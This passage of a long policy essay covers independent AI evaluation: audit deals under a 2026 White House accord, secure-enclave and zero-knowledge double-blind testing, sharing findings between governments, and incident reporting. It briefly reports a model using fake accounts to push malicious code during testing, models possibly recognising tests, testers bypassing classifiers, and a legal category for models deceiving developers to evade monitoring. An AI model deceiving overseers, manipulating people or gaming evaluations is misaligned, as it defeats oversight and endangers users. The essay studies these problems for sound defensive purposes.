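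The objection about dependence on goodwill is harder to answer, since METR admits that this dependence affected its judgment. One commenter wanted evaluators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes under powers granted by Congress, and called for legislation if developers won't agree. METR has also asked for more than OpenAI gave it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. It wants outsiders to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data.

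If no law requires outside evaluation, a developer that finds the terms too demanding can invite nobody. This gives evaluators a good reason to accept some redactions, but not to let the developer veto publication entirely. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version while giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. The developer could then protect its secrets from rivals without being able to hide a bad result from everyone with power over the company. The developer and evaluators could also name an outside lawyer or engineer in advance to settle disputed redactions within a few days.

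### The White House Accord

Six developers now have to negotiate such terms quickly. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers that each company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding and, according to its text, some of it might later become law.

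The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance.

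The auditors have no deadline for finishing any of their work. The order of the existing deadlines is also awkward, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has the standards the auditor is supposed to check. The auditor could use that month to comment on draft standards, but would then be assessing rules it had helped write.

The auditor's job has also become less clear. The September text calls for an independent check on whether the controls work. The December statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, assigns both the internal team and the external auditor to "monitor model safety". An outside firm that monitored models day to day alongside the company's staff would find it hard to judge that work impartially.

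As reported, neither text specifies how much access evaluators must get, limits redactions or requires publication. A company could meet the December deadline with a contract for a week of queries and a confidential report. It could also hire a firm with little experience of frontier models, since six companies are looking for auditors in the same month and few are available. METR has more experience than most, but it doesn't take payment for such assessments.

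Four of the six companies took part in METR's spring report, so they already have terms they could reuse or improve. Publishing those terms would reveal no trade secrets and would let outsiders compare a week of queries at one company with a month of deep access at another. The board committees could get the same information in January by requesting the access agreement along with the auditor's name.

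## Running tests when each side must hide something from the other

Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, wants an outsider to confirm that the model's safeguard works, and the best evaluator has 500 secret questions. If the evaluator sends them through the developer's ordinary service, the developer can read them. If the developer hands over the weights, it loses control of its most valuable secret. A contract can forbid both sides from misusing what they see, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, point out that test questions can also end up in later training data by accident. They cite research that found strong signs of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

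Both sides also have to trust the score. The evaluator needs to know that the answers came from Heron and not from a safer model, and the developer needs to know that the evaluator ran the agreed test. Synthetic questions avoid some of these problems, but they test only what the evaluator can release.

### How a secure enclave runs the test

Some processors have a secure enclave that even the machine's operator can't look into. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign messages, and anyone can check the signatures against the manufacturer's published certificates. The chip also encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops.

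Before sending any data, people elsewhere can check which software the enclave is running. This is called remote attestation, and it relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the hash. Applied to Heron, the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe would go roughly like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the enclave's software. Each builds it from the public source code, or has somebody it trusts do so, and notes the hashes.
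2. One of them rents the machine and starts the enclave. That side can switch it off but has no other special powers.
3. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs a report of the results. The report includes a random number from each side, so nobody can pass off an old report as new.
4. Each side checks the signature, the random number and the hashes. If anything doesn't match, it sends nothing.
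5. The developer uploads Heron's weights and the code that runs them, and the evaluator uploads its questions and marking code. Both use encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
6. Each side reviews the other's code and approves the run. Either can black out secret passages if a checking program confirms that those passages use only permitted functions, none of which can send data out.
7. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed result to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

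The developer never sees the questions, the evaluator never sees the weights, and the company that owns the machine sees only encrypted data.

### What both sides still have to trust

Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which vouches for the keys and writes low-level software that outsiders can't rebuild. They also have to trust that the rest of the software has no serious flaws. Attestation only identifies the program that ran, so the developer can't tell whether 500 questions it has never seen are a fair test. The developer could ask for the marking rules and the number of questions on each topic, or have a cleared third party read the questions.

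Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Some attacks infer secrets from side effects such as timing, and others interfere with the memory. Anyone who extracted a chip's signing key could forge a report for an unprotected machine. Users can reject chips with outdated firmware and put the machine in a building that neither side controls.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) suggests running the same test on enclaves from several vendors, so that each side can rely on the vendor it trusts. This makes the score harder to fake, but it also makes the secrets easier to steal, because a thief needs to break into only one of the enclaves. That is probably a bad trade when the test questions are classified.

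### The trials so far

In 2024 staff from the UK AISI and Anthropic tried the method with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes software for computing on other organisations' private data. Instead of real secrets, they used the small public model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the process took 28 minutes, but moving and processing data took only 1 minute 11 seconds of that. The participants spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call.

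Schnabl and colleagues tested a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), so they had to compress the model and run it on an ordinary processor. The compressed model produced 1.84 tokens a second in the enclave, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU, and cost about 48 times as much per token. The enclave itself accounted for only a factor of 2.2 of that increase. On a general knowledge test, the model scored 51.4 per cent in the enclave and 58.9 per cent on the GPU. The compressed model scored about the same outside the enclave, so the compression and other settings probably caused the drop.

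Newer GPUs have their own enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU version to have an overhead of about five times, while Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia figure of less than 5 per cent, but neither group measured the overhead.

In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first trial with real secrets on both sides, which tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single Nvidia H100. AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, used prompts from MLCommons, an industry body that builds benchmarks. These prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own secret prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the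 evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

This trial's weakness is that Google had too many roles. An enclave protects its users from the cloud company unless that company colludes with the chip's manufacturer, but here the cloud company was also the developer that the prompts had to be hidden from. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect or restrict all the code that handled its prompts, because Google couldn't run Gemini with open-source components alone. Outsiders also couldn't reproduce the exact build of the enclave's operating system. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the prompts, but their secrecy depended partly on trusting Google. Using a neutral cloud company would fix most of this, if Google were willing to send its weights there.

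AVERI's staff decrypted and marked the answers themselves, so the attestation didn't cover the marking. Trask and colleagues published no scores.

None of these trials used classified questions. NIST describes a collaboration between CAISI and OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data, which could lead to a trial that does use them. An enclave inside a classified data centre would be especially useful because nobody there could read the developer's weights.

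### How much a score gives away

Even a perfect enclave releases a result that contains information about the secrets inside. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and a result with N possible values reveals at most log₂ N bits. A score on 500 questions has 501 possible values, so one run reveals at most log₂ 501, or about 9 bits. These limits add up over repeated runs.

| Result released | Possible values | Most that 1 run can reveal | Most that 3 runs can reveal | Most that 100 runs can reveal |
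|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 501 | 9 bits | 27 bits | 897 bits |
| Score to the nearest 10 per cent | 11 | 3.5 bits | 10 bits | 346 bits |
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit | 3 bits | 100 bits |

Real scores reveal less than this, because some scores are much more likely than others. But the answers to 500 yes-or-no questions take only 500 bits to write down, so 897 bits could in principle be enough to reveal all of them.

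A dishonest developer could exploit this without breaking the enclave. Suppose the questions are about weapons materials, and the list of materials is secret. The developer submits an ordinary version of Heron, which scores 310. It then submits a version rigged to give nonsense whenever a question mentions a particular material, and the score drops to 298. If Heron's other answers haven't changed, 12 of the questions it got right must mention that material. By repeating this with other materials, the developer would have checked 99 of them after 100 runs.

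Releasing only a pass or fail result helps less than the table suggests. If the pass mark is 300, the developer can rig Heron to score exactly 300, so that one more wrong answer turns a pass into a fail. The developer would need about nine runs to find that point by repeatedly halving the range. The remaining runs could check about 90 materials, though each would show only whether a material came up, not how often.

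This makes the limit on repeat runs more important than how coarse the result is. The evaluator can enforce the limit by refusing to approve another run. It should count runs per question set, regardless of which version of Heron the developer submits, and keep a fresh set for retesting after a repair.

Scores are much less of a threat to the weights. The weights of Schnabl and colleagues' compressed model take up about 32 billion bits, so 897 bits would be almost useless to a thief. But scores can leak small trade secrets. An evaluator could write marking code that reports the model's number of layers as its "score" in a single run, so the developer has to read that code before approving it. An evaluator that receives the full answers, as AVERI did, learns far more about the model than one that receives only scores.

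### The precedent of warhead inspections

Arms control experts have worked on a similar problem for decades. An inspector wants to confirm that an object is a real nuclear warhead, but its owner can't let the inspector learn the design. Radiation measurements would confirm this but also reveal the design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the measurement, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a green or red light. Britain and Norway built a prototype in a joint project that began in 2007.

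Neither side has much reason to trust a device that the other could have tampered with. The owner worries that it stores the measurement, and the inspector worries about a hidden switch that turns the light green. The two sides can design the device together, build several copies and let the inspector choose at random which copy to use and which to take apart. Rebuilding an enclave's software from source is a similar check, but users can't easily take the processor apart.

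In 2014 the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak published a protocol in *Nature* that avoids recording the secret. The inspector fires neutrons at the object, and detectors on the far side count those that get through. The owner secretly preloads each detector with a count chosen so that a genuine warhead would bring every detector to the same total. If that total is 1,000, the owner preloads 700 where a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through, and 400 where it lets 600 through. A genuine warhead then gives about 1,000 at every detector, so the inspector learns nothing about its shape. If a fake lets 450 through at the first position, the detector there reads 1,150. Chance variation is only about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so the inspector would notice.

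The owner could cheat by preloading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector also measures a reference warhead and decides at random which set of detectors to use on which object. A cheating owner has a one in two chance of escaping detection in each round, and about one in 1,000 over ten rounds. The inspector can take the reference warhead from a deployed missile, where the owner is unlikely to have put a fake.

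Governments have tried information barriers in exercises, but no treaty has yet relied on one to confirm that an object is a warhead. For AI, a single pass-or-fail light would be enough to decide whether to release a model, but a red light would be no more useful for fixing the model than a warning without details.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography can replace some of the trust in hardware. The simplest tool is a commitment, which fixes information in advance without revealing it. The developer publishes a hash of Heron's weights before the test, and can't swap in other weights later without changing the hash. The evaluator does the same with its questions and marking rules. Somebody could guess a short secret by hashing every possibility, so the evaluator adds a long random number before computing the hash.

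A zero-knowledge proof can convince somebody that the committed weights produce a particular answer to a particular question, without revealing anything else. The commitment alone doesn't show which model produced the answer. Running a language model consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. To check a claimed product A × B = C without redoing the multiplication, a verifier can multiply both sides by a random list of numbers and compare the results. If C is wrong, the results will almost certainly differ. Proof systems apply related random checks to committed numbers, and zero-knowledge systems also mask the values so that the checks don't reveal the weights.

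The time needed to prove a model's inference has fallen very quickly. *DiFR* (2025) cites about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles a model with 400 billion parameters. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) describes a rival system and compares it with FlashProve. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives a measurement for zkLLM, a system from 2024.

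| System | Model | Cost of proving | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 388 seconds for one run of the model | Much smaller model |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 111 tokens a second on one H100 | By default, confirms only one token per proof |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds, or 6.4 cents, for 4,096 tokens | Not zero-knowledge, and the proof is 135 MiB |

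Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a text as to compute it. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary installation takes to process the same input. Both are far too slow for all of a developer's traffic but fast enough for a test. In a test of 500 multiple-choice questions, confirming one token per question would be enough. If each question fitted into 1,024 tokens, FlashProve could prove all the answers in about 77 minutes on one H100. Committing to the weights in a suitable form takes additional time, which *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports as 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters for models of up to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a 400-billion-parameter model would take 14 to 16 hours, once per version.

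Lighter methods check only random parts of the computation. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI* commits to a run of Llama-2-7B in 5.8 milliseconds, but each proof contains some of the weights, which rules it out for most closed models. Sable also leaks information about the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, and recommends Sable for open models.

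The main limit of zero-knowledge proofs for secret tests is that they hide the weights from the evaluator but not the questions from the developer, which has to run the model on them. If the developer commits to its weights before seeing the questions, it can't tune the weights to them, but the evaluator still can't safely reuse the questions. Revealing classified questions to the developer isn't an option, so an enclave is more practical for those.

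### Whether the tested model is the one people use

A developer could pass every test with one version of Heron and serve the public another. It might do so to save money rather than to deceive anyone. Song lists ways a provider can cut costs without changing the model's name, including switching to a smaller model when demand is high, compressing the weights, skipping layers and shortening the model's reasoning. Users would struggle to notice any of these changes from the model's text alone.

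Schnabl and colleagues extend the enclave to cover this. After a test, the enclave publishes a signed record that links the model's hash to its score. Users then talk to a model in another enclave, which compares the hash of the model's weights with that record and does not start if they differ. Each reply comes with a signed statement linking it to the tested model. Microsoft's confidential inference service already does part of this. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), it publishes which versions of the model, the software and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) it has approved.

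For a safety test, the two sides have to match more than the weights. Heron's safeguard is a separate filter, which a developer could switch off without changing the weights, so the hash must also cover the filter, its settings, the system prompt and the tools. Developers change these often, and every change breaks the match, so the two sides would need to agree in advance which changes require a new test. Schnabl and colleagues would also let a developer test a compressed model as an approximation of the full model it deploys. The gap of 7.5 percentage points in their own results suggests this could be misleading. Many developers also run models on chips without suitable enclaves. Song mentions Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

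Zero-knowledge proofs don't need special chips, but the model they cover may differ from the one the public uses. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary with the hardware and with how the server groups requests, so FlashProve and Sable prove the output of a version rewritten in whole numbers. Solberg reports that Sable's version picks the same most likely next token as the original in 86.3 per cent of positions, so a rare dangerous answer might appear in one version and not in the other. A developer could avoid this mismatch by serving the whole-number version to the public. That version is somewhat less accurate, but Solberg found it nearly as fast. Song's own system checks samples of the original arithmetic instead, but at its default settings a provider could skip almost half the computation in every reply and still pass.

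Random checks of live traffic may be the most practical method for now. The developer would commit to its log of replies, the evaluator would pick some at random, and an enclave holding the tested version would recompute them, allowing for small rounding differences. If the developer had substituted another model in 5 per cent of replies, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. The enclave would have to process users' conversations, but nobody would need to read them.

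These checks cover only replies that the developer logs. They would not reveal a second copy of Heron that staff used internally without the safeguard, just as a green light on one warhead doesn't show that its owner has declared all the others. To look for such a copy, an evaluator would need the developer's records of what its computers were running and someone inside the company willing to say whether those records were complete.

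## Sharing models and findings between governments

Governments that share secrets can rarely verify that their partners protect them. They rely on markings, written promises and each partner's knowledge that it will receive less in future if it breaks a promise. AI security institutes want to share evidence in a similar way, but much of it concerns companies' unreleased models.

### How allies pass secrets to each other

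An American official who writes a classified report marks which foreign governments may read it.

| Marking | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|
| NOFORN | No foreign government or foreign national, however close the ally |
| REL TO USA, GBR | American and British officials |
| REL TO USA, FVEY | American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand officials |
| ORCON | Only recipients the originator has approved |

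Intelligence services need the supplier's consent to pass on information from another government, a restriction they call the third-party rule. If the US gives Britain a report, Britain may not show it to France without American consent, even if Britain rewrites it in its own words. The default inside the US government is more open. Under President Obama's executive order on classified information, an agency can usually pass another agency's classified information to a third agency unless the originator has marked it otherwise, for example as ORCON (originator control), which requires the originator's consent. Readers still need a clearance and a need-to-know.

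Suppose British testers find that an unreleased version of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier, helps with a cyberattack in 9 of 30 attempts. They used an intrusion technique that the NSA had shared only with Britain, and now they want to warn Japan. They need the NSA's consent because the report would reveal the technique, and the developer's consent because they signed a non-disclosure agreement. If they can get the same result with a publicly known technique, they need only the developer's consent. Testers who expect to share their findings should therefore avoid using another government's secrets in the test where they can.

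### Five Eyes

British and American signals intelligence authorities signed the UKUSA agreement on 5 March 1946, and the two governments published it only in 2010. Each side promised to give the other its intercepted messages, decryptions, translations and methods. Either could withhold a category of work only with the other's consent. Neither would work with a third country on signals intelligence until both thought it advisable. Canada joined within a few years, and Australia and New Zealand became full partners in 1956, which is why the alliance is called Five Eyes.

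The arrangement has lasted largely because every member would lose by leaving. Britain brought skilled codebreakers and listening posts around the world, and the United States brought money and machines. The members also accept each other's security clearances and place staff in each other's agencies, so the people who supply a secret often know the people handling it. British law makes it a crime for an official to make a damaging disclosure of information that another state supplied in confidence. No court can punish a government, though, so the supplier's main sanction is to stop sharing.

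Governments do stop sharing information with partners that leak it, sometimes only briefly. After the Manchester Arena bombing in May 2017, American officials leaked details of the investigation to the press. British police stopped sharing information about the case with the United States, then resumed about a day later after receiving assurances. In 2010 a British court ordered the government to publish seven paragraphs summarising what American officials had told MI5 about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a detainee. Ministers had warned that publication would endanger American cooperation, and the case helped persuade Parliament to extend the use of closed hearings in 2013.

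Other failures did more harm:

- Canadian police gave American agencies inaccurate information about Maher Arar, a Canadian citizen, without attaching the usual restrictions on its use. The United States sent him to Syria in 2002, where his jailers tortured him. A Canadian inquiry found that American officials had very likely relied on the police information.
- Germany passed on claims about Iraqi biological weapons from a source codenamed Curveball, but didn't let American officers question him until 2004. The United States had by then used his claims to justify invading Iraq. He later admitted that he had lied.
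- Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer with a clearance, sold Five Eyes intelligence to Russia for more than four years before his arrest in 2012.

The Curveball case is the most useful warning for governments that share findings about AI models. An ally that receives a finding without access to the model can't check it, just as American analysts could read Curveball's claims but couldn't question him before 2004.

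The alliance also did not prevent the United States from cutting Britain off from nuclear weapons research. British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created Restricted Data, ended the exchange. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. It regained access in 1958, once it had tested a hydrogen bomb and had something to trade. Congress relaxed the law that year, and the two countries signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation.

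### The British and American institutes

The two institutes signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. They agreed to align their methods, share information about models' capabilities and risks, explore staff exchanges and run at least one joint test on a publicly available model. The memorandum isn't a treaty and gives neither institute a right to the other's results. When Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the US institute that August, the institute said it would work with its British partners on feedback to the developers. *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, May 2026) reported that both developers' agreements had since been updated.

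The US and British institutes published joint tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 in December. In the US institute's cyber tests, o1 solved 45 per cent of 40 public challenges, and the best comparison model solved 35 per cent. The British institute used a different set, mostly its own private challenges. On the tasks it rated as apprentice level, o1 solved 36 per cent and the best comparison model solved 46 per cent. Both sets were small enough that chance could explain either gap, but a government that had seen only one result would have been too confident about how o1 ranked.

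The institutes later attacked Anthropic's safeguards together, and government testers found a way to bypass its classifiers. A US–UK technology agreement in September 2025 promised further cooperation between the institutes, including staff exchanges. That December, the press reported that the US had suspended the wider agreement over trade disputes unrelated to AI testing.

### The international network

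The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes a narrower purpose of improving how members measure and test advanced models. Members don't use the network to decide which models are safe enough to release.

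The network's members have no common treaty on protecting secrets, though some pairs do, such as the United States and Japan. Its joint tests have therefore relied on material that everyone could see. The first used Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone could download, so each institute could run its own copy and compare results. Later tests covered AI agents and several languages.

Without such a treaty, members can still exchange staff, test methods, software and results on public models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes, as well as evaluators in the United States, already use Inspect, the British institute's free testing software. Shared software makes results easier to compare, but an error in it could mislead everyone who uses it. Members can't exchange classified questions through the network, and they need a developer's permission to share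 results on an unreleased model. Developers could give much of this permission in advance by naming allied institutes as permitted recipients in their testing agreements.

### The 2026 dispute over British access

In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) reported in July that the US administration was dictating which companies could use new Anthropic and OpenAI models, although the White House called the process voluntary.

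Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. It was the first Anthropic model released without testing by the UK AI Security Institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026). Anthropic limited the model to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access. The institute did test OpenAI's Astra, which came out the same week and had a "critical" level of cyber capability by OpenAI's own rating. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that similar American organisations had received Mythos 5.1, and describes fears of a "protectionist" trend. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes British fears that only the US government would review frontier models.

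The reason became clearer on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official added that the developers were American and said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". The Astra test fits that policy only if the US had finished its own tests first, and no account of the dispute establishes that it had.

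The effect of the request depended on whether a model was publicly available in Britain. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before Politico's story. British testers could use public models like any other customer, but too late to influence the launch and without the versions that developers prepare for evaluators. They couldn't use Mythos 5.1 even as customers, because Anthropic wasn't offering it in Britain.

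On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report, repeated the story but had no immediate comment from the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credited lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and wrote that the reversal also covered Google DeepMind. Butcher called the September message an order, whereas Politico had called it a request. The difference may have mattered little to Anthropic, which had lost its best models for weeks after the Commerce Department's June directive.

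The British government confirmed most of this on 12 October. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), Narayan said that the institute's scientists were now evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the US Government". This is good evidence that testing had resumed, but weaker evidence about early access, because the latest generation included models already on sale and the statement included no terms for the next release.

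Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days without access, from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. The gap for Mythos 5.1 was at least 40 days, counting from its launch. No later report describes a new restriction, and in December British ministers were still arguing about how to keep their access. But the White House has not published a promise not to repeat its request.

In effect, the White House exercised originator control over models it hadn't made. An intelligence agency that restricts a report knows what is in it and why it is sensitive, but the government restricted these models before it had finished finding out what they could do.

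### Whether Britain should be able to demand access

UK AISI can neither compel a developer to supply a model nor stop a release. In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers over model access among ten gaps in Britain's framework. They warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government's safety assessment differs from the company's.

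On 19 October the UK government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refuse. The bill could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for instance, an energy company used its model. The power probably wouldn't guarantee a test before release, because it depends on who is using the developer's products.

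Smith objects that Britain depends too heavily on foreign models to risk delaying them, and cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI. The research found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. These figures don't isolate the effect of testing rules. Britain had no law requiring tests of frontier models, so something else must explain its 7 per cent. The EU regulates AI much more heavily, but its figure is only four percentage points higher.

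In December, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), called for developers to give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release, as Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported. She contrasted the £80 million a year that Britain spends on its institute with more than £2 trillion of annual AI spending worldwide. The next day the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a testing law, arguing that if Britain legislated alone it could lose access to the models it needs for its defence. The government prefers to seek common standards, including independent verification, through its G20 presidency in 2027.

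Reynolds is right that a British law couldn't have given Britain access to Mythos 5.1 in September. Anthropic wasn't selling the model in Britain, and if British law had required a test while Washington asked the company to refuse, Anthropic could have satisfied both by staying out of the British market. A law would have more force over a model like Opus 5.5, which its developer wants to sell in Britain. Even then, the developer might launch there a few weeks late rather than defy the White House. Britain therefore needs an understanding with Washington whether or not it legislates, preferably one that sets how long an American head start can last.

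### Testing at home first, or in parallel

The official reason for testing at home first is serious. A model that can find unknown software flaws endangers anyone who hasn't fixed them yet, and each additional user could leak what it finds. Tests can also go wrong. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a British evaluation in which the model used fake accounts to press a real programmer to approve malicious code. An American official could reasonably want to know what a model can do before a foreign agency runs it with reduced safeguards.

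Anthropic had already given Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations. Giving a small team of government testers access through Anthropic's own service would probably have increased the danger very little, and the weights would have stayed with Anthropic. British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones. Securing American systems first leaves British ones exposed for longer if the model leaks or a rival builds something similar.

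Delay also limits what the second test can achieve. Suppose American testing takes 30 days and British testing takes 28. If they start together, both are finished by day 30, but if the British test starts after the American one ends, it finishes on day 58. A developer planning to launch on day 31 will probably not wait, so the British will be testing a product already in use. The 30-day government review under Executive Order 14409 can delay its trusted partners in the same way.

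A second tester is most valuable when it works differently from the first. If two institutes each independently have a 60 per cent chance of finding a serious weakness, together they have an 84 per cent chance. If the second finds only a quarter of what the first missed, because they share software and methods, the combined chance is 70 per cent. The o1 results suggest that the institutes' tests do differ. Testers can also draw different conclusions from similar evidence. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test.

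Parallel testing is the better default, provided the testers use the developer's servers and report any flaw in another country's systems to that country first. A home government that finds a specific danger could still ask for a pause. It should set an end date, say seven days later, and tell its ally about the request, because an ally that learns of a pause from the press has less reason to share its own findings next time.

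### What a country outside the alliances can learn

Brazil belongs to neither Five Eyes nor the network of institutes. Its officials can learn about a frontier model in several ways, but none gives them everything an allied tester might see.

| Route | What Brazil can learn | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Published findings | General trends and some results on named models | Publishers choose what to release and when |
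| Testing a public model as a customer | How the model and its safeguards behave in Portuguese | Possible only after release, with safeguards on |
| Testing open-weight models | Anything its own experts can measure, including what happens without safeguards | The models trail the frontier |
| An agreement with a developer | Results on unreleased models | The developer, or its government, can refuse |
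| A warning from an ally of the United States | A specific danger | The originator must consent |

Published findings can be very useful even to people who can't see the secret test questions. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that, in British tests, the length of cyber task the best models can reliably finish had doubled every five months since late 2024. Anyone can plan around that trend, but Brazil can't independently check it on the most restricted models. CAISI's pause in publishing has also made British reports more important to outsiders.

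Open-weight models offer more independence. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the length of tasks that closed models can handle kept doubling every five months throughout that period, the best closed models could handle tasks roughly 1.7 to 2.6 times as long as the open-weight models could. A Brazilian laboratory that tested only open-weight models would get a fair idea of the threat its hospitals already face from anyone with a powerful computer, but would underestimate the newest restricted models.

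A government can reach an agreement with a developer without belonging to an intelligence alliance, and secure enclaves could make such agreements easier to reach. Singapore's institute has already used an enclave to test a Google model with secret prompts. But a developer's willingness may not be enough. In the autumn dispute, Britain lost access for a time despite having an agreement, an old alliance and a respected institute.

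New laws may also limit what allied governments can pass on. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the British government intends to restrict international information sharing under the cyber bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes countries. This would exclude Brazil, as well as Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, which belong to the testing network that Britain coordinates. If the restriction covers reports of AI incidents, Britain could help those countries design a test but might be unable to tell them which failure made it necessary.

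## Reporting to regulators and to rival companies

A government can pass an AI incident report to its allies only if it has received one. California and the European Union now require developers to report certain incidents, and New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. No comparable law requires a developer to warn its rivals, even when the rivals' models probably have the same weakness.

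### What developers must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage.
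- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside any test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

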